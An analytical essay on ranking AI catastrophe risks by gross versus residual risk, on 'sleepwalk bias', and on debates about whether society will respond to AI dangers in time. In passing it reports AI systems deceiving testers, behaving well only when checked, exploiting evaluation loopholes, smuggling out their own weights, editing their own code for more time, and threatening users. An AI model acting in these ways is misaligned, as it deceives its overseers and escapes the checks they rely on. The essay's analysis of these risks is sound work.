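# Sleepwalk bias and society's expected response in ranking AI risks

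## Gross risk, residual risk and how a response can change the ranking

Rankings of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) help governments decide what to regulate and donors decide what to fund. Such a ranking compares sources of catastrophe, such as criminals using an AI system as a weapon or a system escaping its developers' control. Its compilers can assess how serious each danger would be if nobody responded, or how serious it would be after governments, firms and the public had responded. The two methods can rank the same dangers differently because people respond more strongly to some dangers than to others.

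Forecasters may also misjudge how society will respond. In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert named the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming "sleepwalk bias". This bias makes risk estimates too high, and it can also change their ranking if it inflates some proportionally more than others.

### Where the danger comes from

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, as when a hacker uses one to attack a power station. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. An accident is harm from a system that makes a mistake, when nobody intended the harm and the system was not pursuing an aim of its own. Structural risk comes from how AI changes the conditions under which people, firms and states compete, and it can cause harm even when every system works as its makers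 intended and nobody misuses it. Power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting and unaccountable control, can arise through misuse, such as a coup, or through structural pressures, such as a market that favours the largest firm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. If the crash was an accident, the remedy is better engineering, but if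 it was a structural failure, someone has to change the pressures on the engineers, usually through regulation or liability law. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many structural cases, a change in one agent's behaviour would barely affect the level of risk, so a response has to be collective to make much difference.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a skilled human level across a wide range of mental work. It uses nearly the same four headings, but calls accidents "mistakes" and separates the categories by which countermeasures would help. Harm counts as misalignment rather than a mistake if the system knows, in a very broad sense of the word, that its developer would not want the outcome. For example, a system makes a mistake if it overloads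 a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. It is misaligned if it gives its overseers an answer that passes their checks but that it knows is false. The paper's definition of misuse covers only harm that goes against the developer's wishes, so it excludes a company that uses its own model to seize power. The wider definition above includes that case.

Shah and colleagues then set aside two categories, mistakes and structural risks. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well against mistakes. They are therefore already comparing risks after a response. They leave out structural risks because a developer can do much less about them, since such risks often call for new norms or institutions.

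The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with loss of control under malfunctions next to ordinary unreliability. The grouping affects any ranking, since a category that combines two risks will tend to rank above a category that contains one. The categories can also overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), which is both misalignment and misuse. Because of this overlap, one cannot simply add up the percentages for separate sources to get a total.

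### Gross and residual risk

The terms for risk before and after a response come from risk management in companies and public bodies. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes a risk management guideline, ISO 31000, and a companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, both of which national bodies reissue. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), the Indian edition of the vocabulary, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment is any process that modifies risk. BSI's *Risk management* (2018), the British edition of the guideline, uses the phrase "remaining risk" for what an organisation assesses after treating a risk, to decide whether it is acceptable or needs further treatment. ISO's *Risk management*, a third edition of the guideline, is a committee draft.

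For AI, *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the ISO definition of residual risk and adds that this risk directly affects users and communities. NIST is now revising the framework. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level.

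ISO's vocabulary has no entry for the risk before treatment, whether under the name "gross" or "inherent" risk. The pair of terms therefore needs its own definitions:

- Gross risk is the probability of a catastrophe from a given source if no one reacts beyond a stated baseline.
- Residual risk is the probability that remains after the responses that one can expect.

In the standards, risk combines likelihood with the size of the consequences, and a treatment can change either. Here both terms are probabilities of a catastrophe, so a response that makes a disaster smaller lowers them only if it keeps the harm below the threshold for a catastrophe.

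The more important departure is that the standards are written for an organisation that treats its own risks according to its own plan. ISO defines a "risk owner" as the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk, and the risk of an AI catastrophe has no such owner. Estimating residual risk for a whole society therefore requires a forecast of what legislators, companies, police forces and voters will do, and that forecast can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Residual risk can also include risk that nobody has identified, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, and nobody can plan a response aimed at it.

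### The choice of baseline

A figure for gross risk means little unless readers know which reactions it leaves out. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chance of a misuse catastrophe over some period would be 25% with no safeguards, 10% with only today's safeguards, and 5% with the further safeguards we can expect people to add. Each of these figures could fairly be called the risk of misuse.

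The share of the risk that responses avert depends just as much on the starting point. Responses avert 80% of the risk if the starting point is 25%, but only half if it is 10%. Applying the 80% to the 10% counts today's safeguards twice and gives a residual risk of 2% instead of 5%.

A baseline of no reaction is the hardest to use, because nobody has seen a world in which banks ignore fraud and companies leave a dangerous product running. Existing practice is easier to observe. The BSI edition of ISO 31000 lists the effectiveness of existing controls among the factors a risk analysis should consider. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific mitigation. The examples below also use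 existing practice as the baseline.

Even this baseline is imprecise, because some existing practices are commitments to respond later. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the company tests whether a model is capable of causing severe harm and adds security and deployment restrictions if it is. An analyst may count those restrictions as existing practice, because the company has already adopted the rule, or as a future response, because the company has yet to apply the rule to the next model and might not. The residual risk is the same either way, provided that the analyst counts the restrictions only once.

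It also matters why an estimate fell. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with climate change. People reduced the risk by bringing emissions below the business-as-usual path. Scientists also found evidence that temperature will respond less to emissions than they had feared, which lowered the estimate without anyone having reduced the risk. Only the cut in emissions would belong in an averted share. Ord's estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020) are residual figures, because they allow for a serious effort to reduce the risks. He thought the total under business as usual would be about twice as high. His estimates therefore measure a different quantity from another author's business-as-usual estimates.

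### From gross to residual

With a baseline in hand, the arithmetic is short:

residual risk = gross risk × (1 − averted share)

A response averts part of a risk only if several things happen in turn. Someone has to notice the danger while there is still time. Those with the power to act then have to use it, and what they do has to work. Hence:

averted share = chance of noticing in time × chance of acting once noticed × share of the risk the action removes

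The chance of acting is conditional on people having noticed the risk, and the share removed is conditional on their having acted. Because the factors multiply, society averts only about half of the risk (0.51) even when each factor is 0.8. The averted share can never exceed the smallest factor. If the chance of noticing in time is 0.5, even a perfect remedy that everyone adopts at once averts no more than half of the risk.

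Here is the formula at work on misuse and misalignment. All the inputs are invented.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gross risk | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of noticing in time | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of acting once noticed | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Share of the risk the action removes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Averted share | 0.504 | 0.20 |
| Residual risk | about 5.0% | 6.4% |

Misuse is a larger risk than misalignment before the response, but a smaller one after it. A narrower gap than the one in the table would still reverse the ranking. For example, if responses avert 20% of the misalignment risk, misuse drops to second place once they avert more than 36% of the misuse risk. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance of noticing misalignment in time would have to rise from 0.5 to above 0.95 to restore the original order.

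The example shows that anyone who ranks dangers by gross risk is tacitly assuming that responses won't differ enough to change the order. It doesn't show that the real numbers look like these, and an analyst who thinks people would notice and act on both dangers equally well should keep the original order.

The formula describes a single chance to respond. People may get several chances when a danger builds up through many small harms, but they get no second attempt when it arrives as one irreversible event. Two independent attempts that each avert 20% of the remaining risk together avert 36% of the original risk.

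A residual figure is also of limited use for deciding where to assign money or staff. It estimates how likely a catastrophe from a given source is, but not how much further extra resources would lower that likelihood. The reduction might be large for the smaller risk and almost nothing for the larger.

### Why averages mislead

So far each risk has had one gross figure and one averted share, but in practice nobody knows either. Averaging one's guesses for each and multiplying the averages gives the wrong result whenever the strength of the response depends on the size of the danger.

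In another example with invented numbers, two worlds are equally likely. The gross risk from some source is 20% in the dangerous world and 4% in the mild one, so the mean is 12%. If people respond more strongly to the greater danger, averting 60% of the risk in the dangerous world and 10% in the mild one, the residual risks are 8% and 3.6%, with a mean of 5.8%. If they instead avert 10% in the dangerous world and 60% in the mild one, the residual risks are 18% and 1.6%, with a mean of 9.8%.

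The average averted share is 35% in both cases. Multiplying the averages therefore gives 12% × 0.65 = 7.8% both times, which is two points too high for the strong response to the large danger and two points too low for the weak one. The missing term is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

mean residual risk = mean gross risk × (1 − mean averted share) − covariance of gross risk and averted share

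The covariance is plus two percentage points when the response is stronger where the danger is greater, and minus two when it is weaker there. Two sources of risk could therefore have the same average size and the same average response effect, yet differ by four percentage points in residual risk. A survey that collects only those two averages from experts cannot recover the difference. It has to ask for the residual risk directly, or for the share of risk averted in the worlds where the danger is great.

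Society's response tends to grow with a danger when people can see it. If AI systems turn out to be a great help to criminals, there will be victims, prosecutions and alarming test results, and the worse the problem is, the more of these there will be. When a danger is hidden, the response can be weakest where the danger is most serious. A misaligned system that poses only a mild danger might be clumsy enough for its developers to catch and correct, while a more dangerous one might behave well whenever anyone is checking, leaving its developers with less reason to act.

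There is some evidence that testing can fail in this way. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. NIST cautions more generally that some AI risks may be latent at one point in a system's life and grow later. But the headings above do not neatly separate visible dangers from hidden ones, since a state could use AI to help run a secret weapons programme and a misaligned system could fail in public.

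### Responses that reach more than one risk

The formula includes a separate response for each source of risk, but many responses affect several sources at once. Shah and colleagues propose monitoring and access restrictions both against misuse, to keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors, and against misalignment, to limit what an untrustworthy system can do. If a wave of AI-assisted crime led companies to install these controls, the risk from misalignment could fall even if nobody had noticed that risk. An estimate of misalignment risk that counts a response only if people notice misalignment would leave out this reduction.

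A response can also add risk. In its guideline (BSI edition), ISO warns that treatments might not produce the expected outcomes and can introduce new risks that need managing. For example, restricting the most capable systems to a few vetted users could lower the risk of misuse by outsiders but raise the risk of power concentration by giving those users an advantage.

Reducing misalignment risk may increase misuse risk more directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AGI that pursues the goals of the people in charge of it will do so even when those goals are bad. The invented figures in the table illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose that better alignment techniques allow action to remove 0.8 of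 misalignment risk instead of 0.5. Residual misalignment risk then falls from 6.4% to about 5.4%. Suppose also that the same techniques make systems more useful to malicious people, and that the gross risk of misuse rises from 10% to 12%. Residual misuse risk then rises from about 5.0% to about 6.0%, which cancels the gain and ranks misuse first again.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hold that the trade-off is not inevitable, because alignment methods that do not increase misuse risk are possible in principle. They look to robustness, AI control methods and above all good governance to reduce the misuse risk from aligned systems.

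## The case that forecasters underestimate society's response

Schubert set out the argument for sleepwalk bias in an essay, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. He wrote that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity.

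One of the two main causes Schubert gives is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. A forecaster can simply extend a curve of AI capabilities, but has to know something about legislatures, insurers and newspapers to judge what happens once AI starts to hurt people.

The other cause is that people confuse warnings with predictions. A prediction, in Schubert's sense, is what the speaker would bet on, so it gives the residual risk. A warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless someone takes appropriate action, so it gives the gross risk. Anyone who mistakes a warning for a prediction will overestimate the residual risk, even if the speaker judged society's response correctly. Asking the speaker a clearer question would fix that mistake, whereas a forecaster who has simply extended a trend needs to model society's reaction.

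Schubert adds that people may have a motive for the blurring. Everyone knows that somebody will respond to a looming disaster, so a warning about what would happen if nobody did isn't very alarming. Simply predicting that the disaster will happen is more likely to change behaviour.

Schubert concluded only that sleepwalk bias is a pro tanto reason to worry somewhat less about existential risk, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. People who study existential risk might share the bias, since it seems common, or they might have thought about the subject long enough to overcome it or even overcorrect. One commenter compared the essay to a "law" of the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that Adams was making a claim about how things turn out, all things considered, while his own essay described one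 error that raises estimates of risk. He allowed that stronger considerations in the other direction might leave people too optimistic overall.

### When people do sleepwalk

Another commenter answered with disasters that people failed to prevent, among them the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert had never denied that sleepwalking happens. His claim was that people on average expect it more often than it occurs. But the comments prompted him to add, on 24 April 2016, five conditions that make it more likely:

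1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or those who could act cannot easily observe it. Schubert's examples are the financial crisis and, possibly, AGI.
3. People can see the danger, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. Climate change is his example.
4. Conflict gets in the way, as in 1914, or each party leaves the cost of acting to the others, as with climate change.
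5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

These conditions correspond to the three factors that make up the averted share. Speed and poor visibility make people less likely to notice a danger in time. Low salience partly has the same effect, but it also covers cases where people have noticed the danger and are busy with something else. Conflict and free-riding make people less likely to act, and technical difficulty reduces the share of the risk that action removes.

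Forecasters would have to tell these situations apart, and Schubert guessed that they mostly don't. As he put it, "predicted sleepwalking has less variance than actual sleepwalking". That is, forecasters expect a fairly weak response nearly everywhere, while actual responses range from very strong to almost none. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Visible danger | Hidden danger |
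|---|---|---|
| Gross risk | 12% | 7% |
| Averted share that forecasters expect | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Actual averted share | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Residual risk that forecasters expect | 6.0% | about 5.3% |
| Actual residual risk | 1.2% | 6.3% |

The forecasters expect an average averted share of 0.375, but the actual average is 0.5, so they underestimate the response overall, as Schubert says people do. Yet they overestimate it for the hidden danger and rank the two dangers in the wrong order. If they learn about sleepwalk bias and add 0.125 to both expected shares, their average becomes exactly right. Their estimates of the residual risks become 4.5% and about 4.4%, which are still in the wrong order.

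This failure to distinguish cases matters more than the average error when ranking risks, because being more optimistic about every risk does not correct it. Schubert concluded that it is important to model the amount of sleepwalking carefully for different existential risks.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, describes how this happens with climate change. If scientists predict a high chance of extreme warming, alarmed policymakers may adopt strong policies that make it much less likely. Most forecasts don't affect what they predict; for example, predicting when the sun will swallow the Earth doesn't change how fast the sun burns hydrogen.

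Some invented numbers show what a forecaster is up against. Let *p* be the probability of disaster that forecasters publish, and suppose that

true risk = 0.30 − 0.5*p*

If they publish zero, nobody does anything and the risk is 30%. Each ten points of published risk provoke enough work to remove five points of real risk. A forecaster who ignores this reaction publishes 30%, and the risk falls to 15%. If the forecaster then corrects the figure to 15%, people relax and the risk rises to 22.5%. Publishing 22.5% brings it to 18.75%. Each revision halves the distance to the only forecast that is consistent with itself:

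*p* = 0.30 − 0.5*p*, so 1.5*p* = 0.30 and *p* = 0.20

The forecast of 30% is sleepwalk bias in its purest form, a gross risk that someone has published as a residual risk.

A reader's comment on the essay generalizes the point. If the true risk changes continuously with the published risk, at least one forecast must equal the true risk after it is published, because the curve has to cross the line where the two are equal. The same holds for a forecaster who publishes many numbers at once. Repeated correction may not find such a forecast, however. If the true risk were 30% minus the published risk, the correct forecast would be 15%, but a forecaster who started at 30% and kept correcting would alternate between 30% and zero forever.

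When society's response changes abruptly at some forecast level, there may be no forecast that remains accurate once published. Suppose that governments act only on forecasts of 10% or more, and that their action cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. Any forecast of at least 10% makes the true risk 2%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%, so any single number the forecaster publishes will be wrong. The least inaccurate choice is 10%, which overstates the risk fivefold. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving conditional forecasts of 20% if governments do not act and 2% if they do, which both remain true whatever governments decide.

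The commenter thinks most real cases don't involve such jumps, and a government's threshold is indeed rarely that sharp. If the chance of government action instead rises evenly from zero at a forecast of 5% to certainty at 15%, there is again a consistent forecast, at about 10.4%. But that forecast is accurate only because it leaves a 46% chance that governments do nothing. A forecast of 15% would be badly wrong, because it would make government action certain and bring the risk down to 2%.

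A forecaster who cares about the outcome is therefore under pressure to exaggerate. The essay says this is why climate scientists often sound more dire in the popular media than in their papers. They worry that a forecast that accounted for society's adaptation would reduce the concern that drives people to adapt.

The essay recommends conditional forecasts for AI too, and suggests that some of the wide disagreement over AI risk arises because people assume different responses without saying so. If one forecaster assumes that governments will regulate strictly and another assumes they won't, the two may disagree about the risk while agreeing about the technology. Conditional forecasts don't answer Schubert's point that warnings move people less than predictions do. But officials can see from a pair of conditional forecasts how much they would gain by acting (18 percentage points in the example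 above), which they can't see from a warning alone.

### Holding other people's behaviour fixed

The error behind sleepwalk bias may be more general. The 2022 essay *General equilibrium thinking* borrows two terms from economics to describe how people choose what to do. Partial equilibrium thinking means looking for the best action while holding everyone else's actions fixed, whereas general equilibrium thinking assumes that everyone else will adjust in response. According to the essay, partial equilibrium thinking is more common among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

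One of its examples is a donor who pays for malaria nets. A government may respond by moving some of its own malaria spending to tuberculosis, and the donor would then have partly paid for tuberculosis treatment without intending to. The essay recommends that analysts estimate the direct benefit and the likely reallocation separately, even if they conclude that the reallocation is small.

Schubert pointed out in a comment that people also adjust to events the analyst had no part in, such as warning shots, and that his own essay was about this. He cited the social theorist Jon Elster, who uses the term "younger sibling syndrome" for the tendency to underestimate how much other people change their behaviour when circumstances change. If Elster is right, forecasters of doom are making a common mistake about other people, not one peculiar to forecasters.

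Another commenter objected that general equilibrium has a precise meaning in mathematical economics, where it concerns different markets, and proposed "indirect strategic responses" instead. The objection is fair, but it applies only to the term, not the distinction. A gross risk is a partial equilibrium figure because it holds everyone's behaviour at the baseline.

### Barnett on the "assumption of an inattentive humanity"

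Schubert's essay was about existential risk in general. In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, made a similar case about AI. He argued that many stories about AI catastrophe rest on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which society fails to see the danger until it is too late, or does little about it, unless a small community of AI safety researchers steps in. One of his examples was a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which the public forgets serious AI incidents within days. Schubert had already objected to that scenario, arguing that people react more strongly to harm from a new and poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year.

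Barnett traced the assumption to an older picture of how advanced AI would arrive. In 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, described a small team in a basement whose program learns to rewrite itself and becomes vastly more intelligent within weeks or hours. In that picture AI has no large visible effects until the end, so society has nothing to react to. Two of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking, speed and poor visibility, would hold. Barnett thought that the rise of language models had made this very unlikely, and that companies would instead release increasingly powerful systems widely and publicly.

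He expected regulation to grow stricter and broader as they did so, for three reasons. People think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. AI capabilities will increase noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate and study failures. And people naturally care about not being killed by AI. His evidence came from 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI, the British government's AI safety summit, a statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction, and a congressional hearing. These happened while AI was still relatively harmless, and their timing suggested to him that progress in language models had prompted them more than any campaign had.

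Barnett also estimated a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States will adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulation, or to have a separate "lie detector" model assess its answers. He did not claim these methods would be foolproof, but he expected that if deception proved very hard to catch, evidence of the difficulty would accumulate and regulators would adapt.

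The forecast covers whether people will notice and act, not how much their action will achieve. If rules of this kind removed half of the risk from deceptive systems, a 60–90% chance of adopting them would avert an expected 30–45% of that risk, and less if the rules came after the danger. Barnett accepted part of this. He feared hasty, badly designed regulation more than no regulation, and cited the 1998 US copyright law, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even without infringing copyright. He also doubted that society would by default deal with a slow drift in the values of future AI systems.

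In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that was one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Lawfare noted at the time was more computation than anyone had yet used to train a model. The revocation suggests that Barnett, who accused others of ignoring reactions, had himself extended a trend, though it does not refute a forecast that runs to 2035. Companies that bear the costs of regulation and politicians who think it excessive also respond, and a forecast of society's response has to include them.

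### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from using it rather than developing it. Adoption is slow because companies have to build products and reorganise work around them, and in high-stakes fields safety concerns and regulators slow it further. This gives institutions time to respond. The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new curbs such as circuit breakers.

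They apply the same reasoning to misalignment, arguing that a system has to perform reliably in less critical work before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions. A system that interprets commands too literally would fail at that stage, and the organisation would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They consider deception by AI systems an engineering problem. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that a dangerous system fails early and visibly. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and a model that can do this might pass the early stages without being safe.

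The historical record of adaptation is also mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators responded slowly to social media, partly because its harms are hard to attribute to any one product. Harms from cars were easier to attribute, yet for decades nobody regarded safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), contains a small piece of evidence for the first of Schubert's causes. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a detailed account of what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and his predictions about social effects mostly wrong in direction, which he conceded. This is what we would expect if extending a technical trend is easier than modelling people, though he is only one forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI election manipulation,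 which many people had thought imminent, had not materialised, while the mental harm that some users suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's latest full statement of their view is more guarded. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal at all. Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's unforeseen capabilities might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They recall that when self-spreading malicious programs first appeared on the internet, the remedy was better browsers, automated testing, faster patching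 and rewards for people who reported flaws, not restrictions on access to computers.

But they also say that these transitions were painful, since teenagers could bring down leading commercial websites, and they don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Resilience requires many bodies to legislate, spend and coordinate, and they call the US government's record "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing. In his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan is more optimistic about preparedness for catastrophic risks, writing, "We have work to do but we're on track."

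The May essay also limits how reassuring slow adoption can be. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still held that bottlenecks will spread AI's effects over decades. But he and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their optimism about misuse depends on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers, and on whether governments pay for the defence. Their earlier prediction that institutions will adapt now reads more like an argument that institutions can adapt if they act.

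### Whether the examples are hand-picked

Schubert selected his own examples, and they are disasters that did not happen. A commenter on his essay suggested gathering a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out. The commenter thought this would be hard, and could think of both averted disasters and disasters that happened despite warnings.

Even a long list of averted disasters would not settle whether forecasters underestimate society's response, because they may have exaggerated the danger or people may have been lucky. Adams listed nuclear war among the disasters that humanity saw coming and avoided, but one reader objected that the Cold War included several very close brushes with a nuclear launch and ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart. Hindsight is also selective, since nobody can look back on a catastrophe that left no survivors.

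Suppose a researcher collected 50 forecasts that each gave a disaster a 40% chance, and 10 of the disasters occurred. The forecasters expected 20, so they were too pessimistic. But they might have judged society's response correctly and overestimated the gross risk. To find sleepwalk bias, the researcher would also have to establish what response each forecaster assumed and how society actually responded.

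Schubert's essay contains nothing of this kind, so its claim that the error is common and runs mostly in one direction is a hypothesis. The objection weakens the rest of his argument less, because people do confuse warnings with predictions, and a published forecast can change its own outcome, regardless of how the examples are chosen.

### Whether belief in a response weakens it

If people expect others to deal with a danger, they may do less about it themselves. Schubert wrote in 2016 that optimistic predictions, like pessimistic ones, may be self-defeating, and that it would be dangerous to treat sleepwalk bias as a reason to reduce efforts against existential risk. *On bystander effects regarding AI risk* (Schubert 2022) discusses the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help a victim when others are present. Some have cited this effect to explain why people don't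 invest more in reducing the risks of advanced AI.

Overcorrecting for sleepwalk bias can increase the risk being forecast. Suppose the true risk is 0.30 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the published forecast. If a forecaster overcorrects and publishes 10%, the risk is 25%, five points higher than if they had published the consistent forecast of 20%. A forecaster who corrects for the bias therefore has to allow for the effect of the correction, as the 20% figure already does. This example doesn't show that forecasters judge society's response correctly.

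The effect of a correction depends on who listens to it. Barnett was writing for a small community of researchers and donors, and he urged them to move towards problems that society would otherwise neglect, without becoming complacent. If a few hundred of them switch to other problems, governments will probably carry on much as before. But a ranking that ministers and large funders follow could change society's response. In the invented example that compared misuse with misalignment, responses averted about half of the misuse risk, which left 5.0%, compared with 6.4% for misalignment. Suppose that officials read this, decide that misuse is under control and do less about it, so that responses avert only 35% of the risk. The residual risk of misuse is then 6.5%, which is higher than that of misalignment, so the ranking is wrong because officials acted on it.

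## The case that society will respond too late or to the wrong danger

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large funder of work on AI risk, said that the pessimism of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was almost more about sociology than computer science. He understood MIRI to believe that people won't react until it is too late, won't give up rewards to reduce a risk and won't coordinate, and that the government is feckless. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, quoted him in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023) and replied that his own pessimism depends very little on these claims.

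Moskovitz's list combines three claims: that people will not notice the danger in time, that they will notice it but not act, and that they will act but fail to reduce it. Each claim, if true, lowers a different factor in the averted share, so evidence against one may not weaken the others. Barnett's evidence from 2023, for example, counts against the first two but not the third.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

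Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is mainly about people who notice something and still do nothing. It starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room where smoke began to appear. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. If three students had each decided independently at that rate, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups. But five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw only calm faces. Students who sat with two actors feigning apathy responded 10% of the time.

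A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but according to Yudkowsky it gets people out of the building because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argued that nothing will do this for AGI, because people can dispute every sign short of AGI itself. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought, and a sceptic can say the same about the next task a computer masters.

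Experts also can't raise the alarm by forecasting. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation within 121 years. A random subset, asked instead when machines would do every task better and more cheaply, gave 44 years, and an estimate that changes by 77 years with the wording can't be a basis for common knowledge.

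His essay also contains a more pessimistic claim, which he calls the law of continued failure. A country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become competent after a hundred million of those passwords leak, because a competent country would never have used them. If this law holds, society would respond poorly even to a perfect alarm.

The best reply to the fire-alarm argument is that society can respond without everyone agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Concern can grow without a disaster. With most public dangers, politicians can wait until an accident kills other people, but leaders who believe that AI could kill them too have a reason to act sooner. Social developments can also make worry respectable. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* proposes a broader concept than the warning shot, one that covers new books as well as failures of AI systems,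 and gradual as well as sudden changes of opinion. The scientists' 2023 statement about extinction made worry somewhat more respectable, since anyone who was worried could now point to its eminent signatories. Yudkowsky had mentioned such developments in 2017, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but doubted that they would ever add up to an alarm.

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for concern without a disaster, since governments understood their destructive potential before anyone had detonated one. But the American government first responded to this knowledge by building the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, but they never agreed on the terms. This record counts against the claim that people need a catastrophe to notice a danger, but it supports the claim that they will act without making themselves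 safer.

### Alarms that come too early

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that early warnings can make later ones less effective. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they name the problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, while the technology is too weak to justify it, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology justifies the alarm, people have learned not to take it seriously.

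Science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a red line. Real models crossed it early, by imitating human writing, and their developers responded by instructing them to treat the question as open. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think these models were conscious, but they argue that AI crosses a less clear line before every clear one, and that companies and governments get used to ignoring it. They say this has already happened with OpenAI and Anthropic models that deceived their testers, and with a Sakana AI research system that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task.

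The essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that near misses rarely persuade anyone. By definition nothing terrible has happened, so what one person sees as a warning, another can see as an easily patched bug. He writes that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023 under the name Sydney. Because it had no means of carrying out the threats, people found them funny and turned them into songs and memes.

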